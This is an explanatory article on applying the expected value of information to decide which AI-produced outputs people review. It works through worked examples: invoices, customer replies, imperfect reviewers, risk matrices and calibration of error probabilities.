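# Expected value of information as a rule for choosing which AI outputs people review

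## Why review is rationed and what value of information means

The expected value of information is a quantity from decision analysis, the study of how to choose among actions whose results are uncertain. It measures how much a piece of information would improve the expected result of a decision, as estimated before the decision maker has that information. It can also guide the review of AI outputs. AI systems produce more text, code and decisions than people have time to review, so someone has to choose which outputs take effect without review. Under the value-of-review rule, reviewers start with the outputs where each minute of their time reduces expected loss the most.

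### Output has outgrown reviewer time

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally checks before it joins the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 about nine in ten pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship, and the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer had about doubled.

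The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still commented on roughly three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Comments are an imperfect measure of depth, since a reviewer can read carefully and approve without writing anything. Still, the number stayed at about three while the load doubled, which looks a lot like a limit on how much close review one person can do.

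The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and gives little information about how maintainable the code is. They studied a single firm, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and pushed hard for their use, and they regard its productivity gains as an upper bound for the industry. They advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may go through without human review, but leave open how to allocate scarce attention across AI output.

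Scientific publishing has had the same problem for longer. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that Elsevier received 3.5 million article submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025. It also reports that reviewers on one large submission system accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Invitations on that system more than doubled, so the number of acceptances probably stayed about level while demand grew. AI cannot be the whole cause, because at six ecology and evolution journals the share of invitations that led to a completed review had already dropped from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

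However, AI does add to the work awaiting review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted large language models raised their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on field and background. AI also makes editors' old shortcuts less reliable. Achim notes that manuscripts with more sophisticated prose tended to have less success in publication later if they were written with a language model's help, but more success if people wrote them unaided.

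*Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes a formality when volume stays above capacity for long, even though the reviewers or their organisation are still blamed for errors. The paper also identifies a problem with rationing review by content. An AI system's judgement of the content carries the risk of error that review was meant to contain, and having a person judge it uses up scarce reviewing time. A selection rule therefore has to use estimates that take much less effort than the reviews themselves, and it has to tolerate some error in them.

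### The terms, on one invoice

Suppose a building-supplies firm uses an AI system to draft invoices from delivery notes, and one draft bills a customer for 40 bags of cement. The draft is an *output*, a piece of AI-produced work that the firm can release, withhold or review. At six o'clock the billing software sends every draft that nobody has stopped, so sending is the *default action*. A *review* is a clerk's check of the draft before six, early enough to change what happens to it. An auditor who finds a mistake in the invoice a month later may learn a good deal about the AI system, but the audit is not a review in this sense because the customer already has the invoice.

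The *stakes*, written L, are the loss if a wrong output takes effect. Suppose the lorry really delivered 100 bags at €10 each and the customer will never mention it. Then L is the €600 the firm fails to collect, not the invoice's total of €400. Stakes need the same unit for all outputs so that an invoice and a code change can go on the same list.

The *error probability*, p, is the probability before review that the output is wrong. If two in every hundred drafts of this kind contain such a mistake, p is 0.02. The *correction probability*, q, is the probability that review averts the loss, given that the output is wrong. It is usually below 1 because the clerk may overlook the wrong quantity, or notice it but lack the authority to hold the invoice.

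The *value of review* is the expected result with the review minus the expected result without it, before subtracting the cost of the clerk's time. In the simplest case, it equals p × q × L.

### What information is worth

A review gives people information about an output, and that information is useful only through its effect on what they then do. Decision analysts value every kind of inquiry by how much its information improves the expected result of a decision. If no possible finding would change the decision, the information is worth nothing.

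For example, a fruit grower must decide by evening whether to run the sprinklers, which cost €1,000 a night and protect the blossom completely. Frost on unprotected blossom costs €6,000, and the chance of frost tonight is 10%. With no further information, the grower leaves the sprinklers off, because the expected loss of €600 (10% of €6,000) is less than the €1,000 cost of running them.

Now suppose a forecaster is always right. The grower would sprinkle only on frosty nights, at an expected cost of 10% of €1,000, or €100. That is €500 less than before, and this saving is the value of *perfect information* for this decision.

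Real instruments provide *imperfect information*. Suppose a sensor sounds an alarm on 80% of frosty nights and 10% of the others. It then sounds on 17% of all nights (8% with frost, 9% without), so the chance of frost after an alarm is 8/17, or about 47%. Leaving the blossom bare would then carry an expected loss of about €2,800, so the grower sprinkles. Without an alarm, the chance of frost is only about 2%, and the grower leaves the sprinklers off. The expected loss with the sensor is €290 (€170 for sprinkling plus €120 for missed frosts), so the sensor is worth €310.

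A poorer sensor sounds on 80% of frosty nights but also on 60% of the others. Its alarm raises the chance of frost from 10% to about 13%. The expected loss is then 13% of €6,000, or about €770, which is still less than the cost of sprinkling, so the grower leaves the sprinklers off whether or not the alarm sounds.

| What the grower has | What the grower does | Expected loss | Value of the information |
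|---|---|---|---|
| The 10% figure only | Never sprinkles | €600 | – |
| A perfect forecast | Sprinkles on frosty nights | €100 | €500 |
| The good sensor | Sprinkles after an alarm | €290 | €310 |
| The poor sensor | Never sprinkles | €600 | €0 |

No imperfect source can be worth more than perfect information, because a perfectly informed grower takes the cheaper action every night. The good sensor is worth €190 less than perfect information. Missed frosts account for €100 of the difference and false alarms for €90. A sensor's readings cannot be worth less than zero, since the grower can always ignore them, but the sensor is a bad buy if it costs more than its readings are worth.

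Even perfect information is worthless if it wouldn't change what someone does. If frost did only €900 of damage, the grower would leave the sprinklers off even when frost was certain, so a perfect forecast would make no difference. Likewise, spotting the missing cement is of no use if the billing clerk cannot hold the invoice.

The cap can also be used to rule out a review before anyone studies how good the reviewers are. A perfect check of the invoice would save €12 on average (2% of €600). If the check would take more than €12 of the clerk's time, the firm should skip it.

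### Where the idea comes from

Raiffa and Schlaifer, two Harvard professors, worked out much of the method for business problems in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). They separated choosing an action once an experiment's result is known (terminal analysis) from choosing the experiment itself (preposterior analysis). In preposterior analysis, the analyst finds the best action and its expected payoff for each possible result, then averages those payoffs, weighted by the probability of each result. The frost table is a small preposterior analysis, and so is any plan for reviewing AI outputs, because a manager commits the reviewer's time before anyone knows what the check will find.

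Raiffa and Schlaifer thought it more likely than not that any particular formula in their book had already appeared in print. They recommended formal analysis only for the parts of a problem where the decision maker expects it to be worthwhile, which is a sensible limit for a billing office with hundreds of drafts a day.

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, published "Information Value Theory" in 1966 (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). He was responding to attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of information outside communications. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, so, as Howard pointed out, losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper convey the same information if they are equally probable. A theory that leaves out consequences cannot measure how much an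 uncertainty matters to the person deciding. The same objection applies to choosing AI outputs for review only by how unsure the system is of them.

His worked example is a company bidding for a contract, which it wins if it bids below its rivals. The company doesn't know its own cost of doing the work, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If the unit is a million dollars, the best bid without further information is $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000.

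Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who can reveal either number. Knowing its own cost would add about $10,000 to the company's expected profit. Knowing the lowest rival bid would add about $281,000, 27 times as much, though the range of uncertainty is only twice as wide. The rival bid is worth more because the company can bid just below it, or stay out if the price is too low. Knowing its own cost mainly helps the company avoid contracts that would lose money, and it still has to guess whether it will win.

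No study could reveal more about the cost than a clairvoyant would, so the value of the clairvoyant's answer, $10,000, is the most the company should pay for a cost study. A real study would have to be priced well below that. Resolving both uncertainties together is worth 29/96 of a million dollars, slightly more than the 28/96 that their separate values add up to. The value of one piece of information can therefore depend on what else the decision maker knows, which matters for reviews of outputs that share a source of error.

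### Ranking email by the cost of delay

Microsoft researchers applied this reasoning to human attention in the late 1990s. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) described attention as the scarcest commodity when people use computers and presented Priorities, a family of prototypes that sorted incoming email. According to Microsoft's web page for the paper, the company released Priorities internally in 1998, and Outlook's Focused Inbox is one of its descendants.

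Priorities ranked messages by the expected cost of delayed review. A classifier looked at features such as the sender, the number of recipients and phrases that suggest a deadline, and estimated the probability that a message belonged to each of several classes of urgency. Each class had its own cost per hour of delay. For a given message,

expected cost of delayed review = hours of delay × sum over classes of (probability of the class × hourly cost in that class).

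Suppose a message has a 30% chance of being urgent, in which case delay costs €10 an hour, and a 70% chance of being routine, in which case delay costs €0.50 an hour. The expected cost of delay is €3.35 an hour. If the user will next open the inbox in two hours, an immediate alert is worth €6.70, and the system should send it if the interruption costs the user less than that. If the user will open the inbox in six minutes, the alert is worth only about €0.34. Horvitz and colleagues subtracted the cost of interruption from the alert's value, and inferred that cost from signs such as the user's calendar, keyboard activity and the sound level in the office.

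The evidence that the ranking worked is limited. The researchers trained one classifier on about 1,500 messages. Separately, one of the three researchers rated 200 messages from three days of email on a scale from 1 to 100, and his ratings correlated at 0.9 with the system's scores. This shows close agreement with one person who had helped build the system, but not whether following the ranking reduced anyone's losses.

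Priorities also addressed an easier problem than the billing office's. Its users would eventually read their email, so the only risk was delay, whereas an invoice that nobody checks by six goes to the customer unchanged. The underlying theory assumed that a user who opened a message would take the best action available at that moment, but a clerk can read the draft in time and still miss the 60 bags.

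## Calculating the value of reviewing one output

For example, an online shop might use an AI system to draft answers to customers' questions about their orders. A correct answer saves the shop €1 of staff time, and a wrong one costs it €9 in refunds and follow-up calls. If the shop withholds a draft, a member of staff writes the answer instead, so withholding counts as 0. The gain from releasing a correct output, b, is therefore 1, and the stakes, L, are 9.

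The value of reviewing a draft is the best expected result the shop can get with the review, minus the best it can get without it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to AI agents that can ask their user a question before acting. The agent asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the burden on the user. A review is also a question, but it goes to a reviewer and is always "is this output right?"

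### A perfect reviewer who can only approve or withhold

Without a review, the shop has two choices. Withholding gives 0. Releasing gains b with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so its expected result is

(1 − p)b − pL.

The shop should choose whichever option is worth more. At an error probability of 5%, releasing the draft is worth €0.95 − €0.45 = €0.50, so the shop should release it. At 20%, releasing it is worth €0.80 − €1.80 = −€1.00, so a staff member should write the answer instead. The two options are equally good when p = b/(b + L), which is 10% here.

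A perfect reviewer approves every correct draft and withholds every wrong one, for an expected result of (1 − p)b. Below 10%, the shop would otherwise have released the draft, so the review saves the expected loss, pL. Above 10%, it would have withheld the draft, so the review earns the expected gain from releasing it when it is correct, (1 − p)b. The value is always the smaller of these two amounts:

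value of a perfect review = min[(1 − p)b, pL].

The value of a review rises with p, the probability that the draft is wrong, until p reaches b/(b + L), and falls after that. When p is 10%, a review is worth €0.90. When p is 50%, it is worth only €0.50, even though the shop is much less sure whether the draft is right. The shop would withhold such a draft without a review, so a review adds only the €1 saved in the half of cases where the draft turns out to be correct.

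This kind of review is never worth more than b, however much a wrong answer costs. If a wrong answer cost €999 instead of €9, the peak would move from 10% to 0.1% but rise only from €0.90 to about €1. The shop can always avoid a large loss by withholding the draft, which costs it at most the €1 it would have saved.

The value of review falls beyond the peak only if the shop withholds drafts that are more than 10% likely to be wrong. Many processes don't do this. The billing software in the cement example sends every invoice that nobody has stopped. If the shop's software did the same, a perfect review would be worth pL at every error probability, or €4.50 at 50%. But the shop could gain €4.00 of that without a reviewer, by withholding every draft with a 50% chance of being wrong. A manager who counts the full €4.50 as the value of review is therefore crediting reviewers with €4.00 that a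 better default would provide.

Reviewing also costs money. If a reviewer paid €24 an hour takes 30 seconds per check, each check costs €0.20. A perfect review is worth doing if pL and (1 − p)b are both above €0.20, which holds for error probabilities between 2.2% and 80%. Below that range the shop should release drafts without review, and above it staff should write the answers themselves.

In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) derives the same three-way rule for readers of research papers, who can trust a paper, verify it or ignore it. Verification is worthwhile only for authors of intermediate reputation, where reputation means the probability that a paper is correct. The cost of checking a paper is the value of the attention it takes away from other papers. As AI makes papers easier to write, more of them compete for the same attention, and this cost rises towards bL/(b + L), the highest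 cost at which checking is ever worthwhile. In the shop's case this maximum is €0.90, and at that cost the range of p worth checking narrows to the single point p = 10%. As the cost rises, the range of authors whose papers anyone checks shrinks from both ends, until readers believe or ignore nearly every paper on its author's reputation alone. Kuhle offers no data to test this, but the same arithmetic applies to any set of outputs that grows faster than the time available to check it.

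### When the reviewer can repair the output

Suppose the reviewer can also correct a wrong draft, at no extra cost. Every draft then ends up correct, and the expected result is b whatever the error probability. Below 10%, the improvement over releasing the draft unread is b − [(1 − p)b − pL], which simplifies to p(b + L). Above 10%, the shop would have withheld the draft, so the improvement is b. The value is therefore

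value of a perfect review with repair = min[b, p(b + L)].

Repairing a wrong draft turns a loss of €9 into a gain of €1, so b and L are added together. At p = 5%, the review is worth €0.50, compared with €0.45 if the reviewer could only withhold the draft. The value reaches €1 at p = 10% and stays there, so reviewing a draft that is 90% likely to be wrong is worth the same as reviewing one that is 10% likely to be wrong.

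In practice, repair takes time. If correcting a draft costs €0.40, the value at p = 50% drops from €1 to €0.80 and keeps falling as p rises, because the reviewer makes more repairs. If correcting a draft takes as long as writing a new one, repair adds no value and the earlier formula applies again.

In some work, nearly all the value of review comes from repairing outputs. The correct cement invoice would bring in €1,000, the wrong one brings in €400, and sending no invoice brings in nothing. Correcting the wrong invoice therefore gains €600, while a clerk who could only block it for good would lose €400. So when reviewers repair outputs, L should be measured from the corrected output, which makes it €10 for the shop instead of €9.

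### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Real reviewers miss some errors and object to some outputs that are fine. Let s be the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer flags, and f the share of correct drafts that the reviewer flags by mistake. Suppose the default is release and the shop withholds every flagged draft. The review saves L when the draft is wrong and the reviewer catches it, which has probability ps. It loses b when the draft is correct and the reviewer flags it, which has probability (1 − p)f. The value of acting on the flags is

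psL − (1 − p)fb.

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct drafts. At p = 5%, the flags save an average of €0.27 per draft and cost €0.0475, so the review is worth €0.2225, about half as much as a perfect one. At p = 0.5%, they save €0.027 and cost nearly €0.05, so the shop loses about €0.023 per draft before it pays the reviewer.

When p is 0.5%, the shop should ignore this reviewer, just as the grower should ignore the poor sensor. A flagged draft has only a 5.7% chance of being wrong, which is below the 10% at which withholding becomes the better choice, so the shop should release the draft despite the flag. The review is worth zero because it doesn't change the decision. The shop loses money only if it has a standing rule against sending flagged drafts. With this reviewer, such a rule does harm whenever p is below about 0.9%.

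A weak reviewer is also of little use for very doubtful drafts. Above 10% the default should be to withhold, and the shop would use the review to decide which drafts to release after all. Releasing every draft that the reviewer does not flag is worth

(1 − p)(1 − f)b − p(1 − s)L,

because the shop gains b on the correct drafts that pass and loses L on the errors the reviewer misses. At p = 20% this comes to only €0.04. Above about 21%, a draft that the reviewer has passed is still more than 10% likely to be wrong, so the shop should withhold it anyway.

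The table compares the three reviewers in cents per draft, assuming that the shop makes the better choice when there is no review and always obeys the imperfect reviewer.

| Error probability | Best result without review | Value of perfect review, approve or withhold | Value of perfect review with free repair | Value of imperfect review, always obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95 | 4.5 | 5 | −2.3 |
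| 5% | 50 | 45 | 50 | 22.3 |
| 10% | 0 | 90 | 100 | 49.5 |
| 20% | 0 | 80 | 100 | 4 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 100 | −132.5 |

If the shop can ignore the imperfect reviewer when that is the better choice, the negative entries become zero.

These formulas come from medicine and weather forecasting. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, apply them to diagnostic tests, with disease in place of error and treatment in place of withholding. They trace the release-by-default version to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who used it in 1884 to calculate the average profit from predicting tornadoes. Peirce did not consider places where tornadoes are so likely that people would take precautions by default. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer covered both defaults in 1980. Böttcher and Felder show that an imperfect test, like a perfect one, is worth most when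 the two actions are equally good. For the shop, a review is then worth p(s − f)L, or €0.495. A perfect review would be worth €0.90, so the reviewer's mistakes reduce the value by 45%.

A reviewer's mistakes also narrow the range in which review is worth its cost. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the two ends of that range for an imperfect tuberculosis test. The clinician has no preference between ruling out the disease and testing for it at the lower end, or between testing and starting treatment at the upper end. At €0.20 a check, the range is 4.6% to 16.5% for the shop's imperfect reviewer, compared with 2.2% to 80% for a perfect one. Most of the lost range is at the top, where each missed error costs nine times as much as a correct answer saves.

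A second opinion on flagged drafts reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. If a second, equally accurate reviewer must confirm each flag, and the two make mistakes independently, they catch 36% of errors and wrongly stop 0.25% of correct drafts. At p = 0.5%, following their decisions is worth 1.4 cents, compared with −2.3 cents for one reviewer. At p = 5%, adding the second reviewer lowers the value from 22.3 cents to 16. Böttcher and Felder also assume independence when they combine tests, and they note that real test results may be correlated. For example, two reviewers who misread the same returns policy would confirm each other's false alarms.

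Reviewers who repair outputs can also make correct ones wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends counting four outcomes of a review separately: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case on to someone else. A needless change that makes a correct draft wrong costs the shop €10, ten times as much as needlessly withholding the draft. At p = 0.5%, a reviewer who repairs 60% of errors but spoils one in 200 correct drafts does more harm than good.

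### How the catch rate depends on checking time

So far s has been a fixed property of the reviewer, but people usually catch more errors if they look for longer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which an error that the checker has not yet found is equally likely to turn up in each further minute. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of catching it within t minutes is

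s = 1 − e^(−t/κ).

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes of someone's time later, so catching it saves 590 minutes. If 10% of drafts are wrong, checking at first saves almost 12 minutes for every minute of checking. This rate falls steadily and reaches one minute saved per minute of checking after about 12 minutes, when the checker should stop. By then the checker would have caught about 92% of errors, and 0.85% of drafts would still go out wrong.

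If only 1% of drafts are wrong, the checker should stop after less than a minute, and again 0.85% go out wrong. Below an error rate of 0.85%, checking isn't worth starting. In this model, a more accurate AI system saves checking time but doesn't reduce errors in the released work until its own error rate drops below 0.85%.

This result depends on the shape of the search curve. When Lijo tried curves on which errors become easier or harder to find over time, the share of drafts sent out with errors varied with the AI system's error rate. The diminishing return is more useful for choosing reviews. A two-minute look and a twenty-minute check of the same output differ in catch rate as well as time, so each needs its own value.

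### The working formula

For everyday use, the release-by-default formula can be shortened. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the second term disappears and psL is left. Catching an error is not always enough to avert the loss, so the correction probability, q, takes the place of s. This gives

value of review = p × q × L,
net value = p × q × L − c,

where c is the cost of the review.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on payments in the main US food-assistance programme, shows why detection and correction need separate estimates. In its standard case, 80 of every 100 cases the AI system flags contain an error, and reviewers correct 80% of those, or 64. The programme pays for the reviewers' time on all 100. If reviewers correct only 60% of the errors, the number corrected falls to 48, but the review cost stays the same. Flagged cases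 get no further review in the simulation, so a failed correction is final.

The working formula applies when outputs are released by default. If an output would otherwise be withheld, the value of reviewing it comes from the correct work the review lets through, which p × q × L does not measure. The formula also rests on four further assumptions. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) states three of them for a very similar score, which multiplies the risk of error by the ease of repair and the impact, then divides by the cost of review. According to the paper, such a score can be read as an expected gain only if the probabilities are calibrated, the factors are on a true numerical scale and the losses can be added together. The paper does not claim that its own score meets these conditions in real use.

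Probabilities are *calibrated* if about 5% of the outputs with an error probability of 5% really are wrong. AI systems' own estimates often are not calibrated. In Lijo's example, a checker who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, counting the time lost to extra errors. A checker who believes that errors are ten times more common than they are loses only 7 minutes. This difference is a reason to round an uncertain p up.

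On a true numerical scale, a loss of 3 is three times as bad as a loss of 1, not just worse. Park and colleagues give a wrong number an impact of 1 and an ease of repair of 1.00, and a mistaken conclusion an impact of 3 and an ease of repair of 0.20. At equal risk and cost, multiplying impact by ease of repair gives the wrong number a score of 1.0 and the mistaken conclusion 0.6, so the wrong number is reviewed first. If a mistaken conclusion does ten times as much harm as a wrong number, its score rises to 2.0 and the order reverses. Labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" can't determine which order is right, because any increasing numbers would fit them equally well.

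Losses can be added together if the harm from one wrong output doesn't depend on what happens to the others. If either of two wrong answers would lose the shop the same customer, correcting only one doesn't prevent the loss, yet the formula counts the full loss in the value of each review. The formula can also undervalue a review. If a reviewer finds a mistake that also appears in fifty other drafts, and the shop can then fix them all, that review prevents fifty-one losses.

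False alarms are negligible when (1 − p)fb is small compared with pqL. Ignoring them is usually safe if an error costs hundreds of times as much as a correct output gains, but it isn't safe for the shop. At p = 5%, the working formula, which leaves out false alarms, values the review at €0.27, or €0.07 after subtracting the €0.20 cost of the check. Including false alarms cuts the net value to about €0.02. At p = 1%, the working formula overstates the value of the review by a factor of twelve. An organisation can reduce the cost of false alarms by having someone resolve each flag quickly, so that a correct output is only delayed.

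### The common threshold for escalation

A simpler rule is to escalate when pL, the probability of an error times the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive this rule in *Act or Escalate?* for an AI system that can either act on its own prediction or hand the decision to a person. If a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, the system should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. They prove that this threshold minimises expected cost if the system's probabilities are calibrated, and that a constant bias in those probabilities, in either direction, raises the cost.

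Their model defines the correct answer as the one the person would give, so an escalated decision can't be wrong and escalation costs only the person's labour. This definition makes sense when the task is to predict which of two films someone would rate higher. It doesn't fit the cement invoice, because the number of bags on the lorry doesn't depend on the clerk's opinion. When reviewers can fail, the condition for escalating becomes pqL > c.

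For the shop, review is worthwhile under the simple rule when p is above 2.2%. The threshold rises to 3.7% with a correction probability of 60%, and to the 4.6% found earlier when false alarms are also included. At p = 3%, a check that costs €0.20 is worth €0.27 under the simple rule but only €0.16 under the working formula.

Lonkar corrects the rule differently, by subtracting the errors that remain after review. If r is the probability that an output is still wrong after review, the output is worth reviewing when p > r + c/L. When reviewers introduce no new errors, r equals p(1 − q) and the condition is the same as pqL > c. An advantage of Lonkar's version is that r can also include mistakes that reviewers add. If 2% of the shop's answers were still wrong after review, the shop should review only drafts with an error probability above 4.2%.

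The assumption that reviewers correct every error they see matters most when reviews are expensive compared with errors. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied when to pass an AI system's content-moderation decisions to human moderators, and counted every wrong decision that reached a moderator as caught. It set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected error, so a review is worthwhile when a decision is more than 64% likely to be wrong. If moderators corrected only 80% of the errors they saw, that threshold would rise to 80%. If they corrected 60%, a review would cost more than it saved even when the decision was certain to be wrong.

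## Supplying the stakes and the probability of error

Because the working formula multiplies its inputs, an error in p or L changes the value of review by the same proportion. If a firm overstates every L tenfold, its outputs stay in the same order in the queue, but the firm will pay for too many reviews. The order becomes less reliable when the error is proportionally larger for some outputs than for others, as it is with most of the usual ways of estimating p and L.

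### Putting the stakes on one scale

The formula needs stakes on a *ratio scale*, such as euros or hours of repair work, where twice the number means twice the loss. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) contrasts such scales with *ordinal scales*, like school grades or finishing places in a race, which give only an order. Expected loss is the probability of an error multiplied by the stakes, so it has no meaning when the stakes are on an ordinal scale.

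L should be the average loss from a wrong output, not the largest possible loss. If nine in ten of the shop's wrong answers cost €4 each and the tenth costs €54 because the customer leaves, L is €9. Company records can often supply such figures. In their content-moderation study, Bachar and colleagues based the cost of a missed error on the revenue lost when dissatisfied customers leave, and the cost of a review on moderators' time and hourly pay.

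Estimates made without records can be far too high. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, asked two hospital teams to rate what could go wrong with two antibiotics, then compared the ratings with three years of incident reports. The teams rated most failures between 5 and 7 out of 10 for severity, while the matching reports recorded no harm or minor harm. The researchers suggest that the teams may have imagined the worst effects, whereas the staff who filed reports had seen what happened. The comparison rests on only 13 incidents that matched a failure on the teams' lists.

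Some of the harm that AI outputs can cause is not monetary. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that insurers' methods work well for monetary damage but can miss harm that arises from several risks interacting. A firm that also cares about injuries or privacy has to decide how many euros each is worth to it. This is uncomfortable, but a firm that ranks outputs with monetary and non-monetary stakes in the same review queue is already weighing one against the other.

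### Why multiplied ratings can misrank outputs

Many organisations avoid these estimates by rating severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two ratings. Suppose each step up either scale stands for a tenfold increase:

| Output | Severity rating (loss) | Likelihood rating (probability of error) | Product of ratings | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety notice | 5 (€1,000,000) | 1 (0.01%) | 5 | €100 |
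| Supplier contract | 3 (€10,000) | 2 (0.1%) | 6 | €10 |
| Price list | 3 (€10,000) | 3 (1%) | 9 | €100 |

The contract ranks above the safety notice even though its expected loss is a tenth as large. The notice and the price list have the same expected loss, but the notice scores 5 and the price list scores 9, because multiplying the ratings gives outputs with two middling ratings a higher score than those with one extreme rating.

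Adding the ratings would work better here. The notice and the price list would both score 6, and the contract 5. Krisper describes a hazard analysis from the car industry that adds ratings from logarithmic scales. But addition gives the right order only if one step multiplies the value by the same factor on both scales, and it can't separate two outputs in the same band, even if one loss is nine times the other. In two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues also found that people understood a risk matrix with nonlinear scales better when its labels rose geometrically.

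In Krisper's example, a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week scores 6, and a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months scores 4. The plane leaks 200 litres a year. Krisper says the car leaks about 100, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year, so the misranking is worse than he reports.

The risk analyst Tony Cox is the best-known critic of such scoring. His 2008 paper, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix of severity against frequency may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. If severe hazards tend to be rare, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random. AI errors may well follow this pattern, since a firm is likely to use its best model and most careful instructions for its most important work. Six years after Cox's paper, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*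 found little sign that public health researchers had heeded his warning.

Finer scales don't solve the problem. Hospitals often multiply three ratings from 1 to 10, but Shebl and colleagues point out that the 1,000 combinations give only 120 different scores. The scores 60, 72 and 120 can each arise in 24 ways. *Development and clinical implementation of a digital system for risk assessments* reports that when a radiotherapy department replaced its risk matrix with this kind of product, some failures it had classed as acceptable ranked above failures it had classed as critical. Both methods used ordinal ratings, so the change shows that the choice of method can determine the order, but not which order was right. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) argues that ratings are especially hard to justify for AI, because developers already train and test their systems with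 quantitative measures.

### Rare, very large losses

Suppose an AI system drafts maintenance instructions for a chemical plant. Engineers put the chance of a dangerous error at 0.01% and the resulting loss at between €1 million and €1 billion. If the correction probability is 0.5, a review is worth between €50 and €50,000. At the top of that range, a guess about the loss is enough to make the firm review the instructions before everything else it produces.

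Breaking the guess into parts can help. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates a probability for each step in the chain of events that leads to harm. For the plant, the steps might be a technician following the wrong instruction, the automatic shutdown failing, and people being nearby. If data are scarce, the firm can use broad bands instead of exact figures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a proposal with six levels of severity and a set of likelihood levels, each with defined odds. Bands like these better reflect what people know, provided that the firm calculates with the odds and losses the levels represent rather than with the level numbers.

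The firm may not need a precise L to decide whether a review is worthwhile. If checking an instruction costs €20, the expected benefit exceeds the cost when L is above €400,000 (€20 ÷ (0.01% × 0.5)). The engineers' whole range is above that figure, so the uncertainty affects only the instruction's place in the queue.

The firm can limit the influence of the guess by capping L. With a cap of €1 million, reviewing each of the plant's instructions is valued at €50, so they compete with ordinary outputs for review. However, if the true loss is €100 million, the firm may pass up a review worth €5,000 to do one worth €60. A cap also treats all losses above it as equal, so only p and q determine the order of the most dangerous outputs.

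Alternatively, the firm might create a separate tier for outputs that could cause a loss above €1 million, set aside five hours a week to review them, and rank them only against one another. This prevents a wildly high estimate from using up the whole review budget, or a cautious one from leaving these outputs unreviewed. However, the five hours may prevent less harm than they would elsewhere, and staff who want a quick release have a reason to estimate the loss at €900,000 to avoid the tier. A tier is probably the better choice if nobody can estimate L to within a factor of ten, because managers can at least see how much time they are committing to an uncertain danger.

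### What calibration requires

To check whether error probabilities are calibrated, a firm sorts reviewed outputs into groups with similar p and compares each group's average p with the share of its outputs that were wrong. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*.

Calibration is different from the ability to rank. A source that gave every output the firm's average error rate would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between outputs. A common measure of ranking ability is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher p than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

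The value-of-review rule needs error probabilities that are both correctly ranked and accurate in size. Suppose a model's stated confidence implies error probabilities of 5% for one output and 10% for another, while the true figures are 1% and 40%, so the ranking is correct. If the stakes are €3,000 and €1,000, the stated figures give expected losses of €150 and €100, but the true ones give €30 and €400, so the firm would review the wrong output first.

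*Recalibration* corrects this by replacing each stated figure with the error rate among past outputs that had a similar figure. It needs a record of outputs from the same kind of work that people have checked for correctness.

### The model's own confidence

The easiest way to get p is to ask the model how likely it is to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested this on 15 leading models with 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly.

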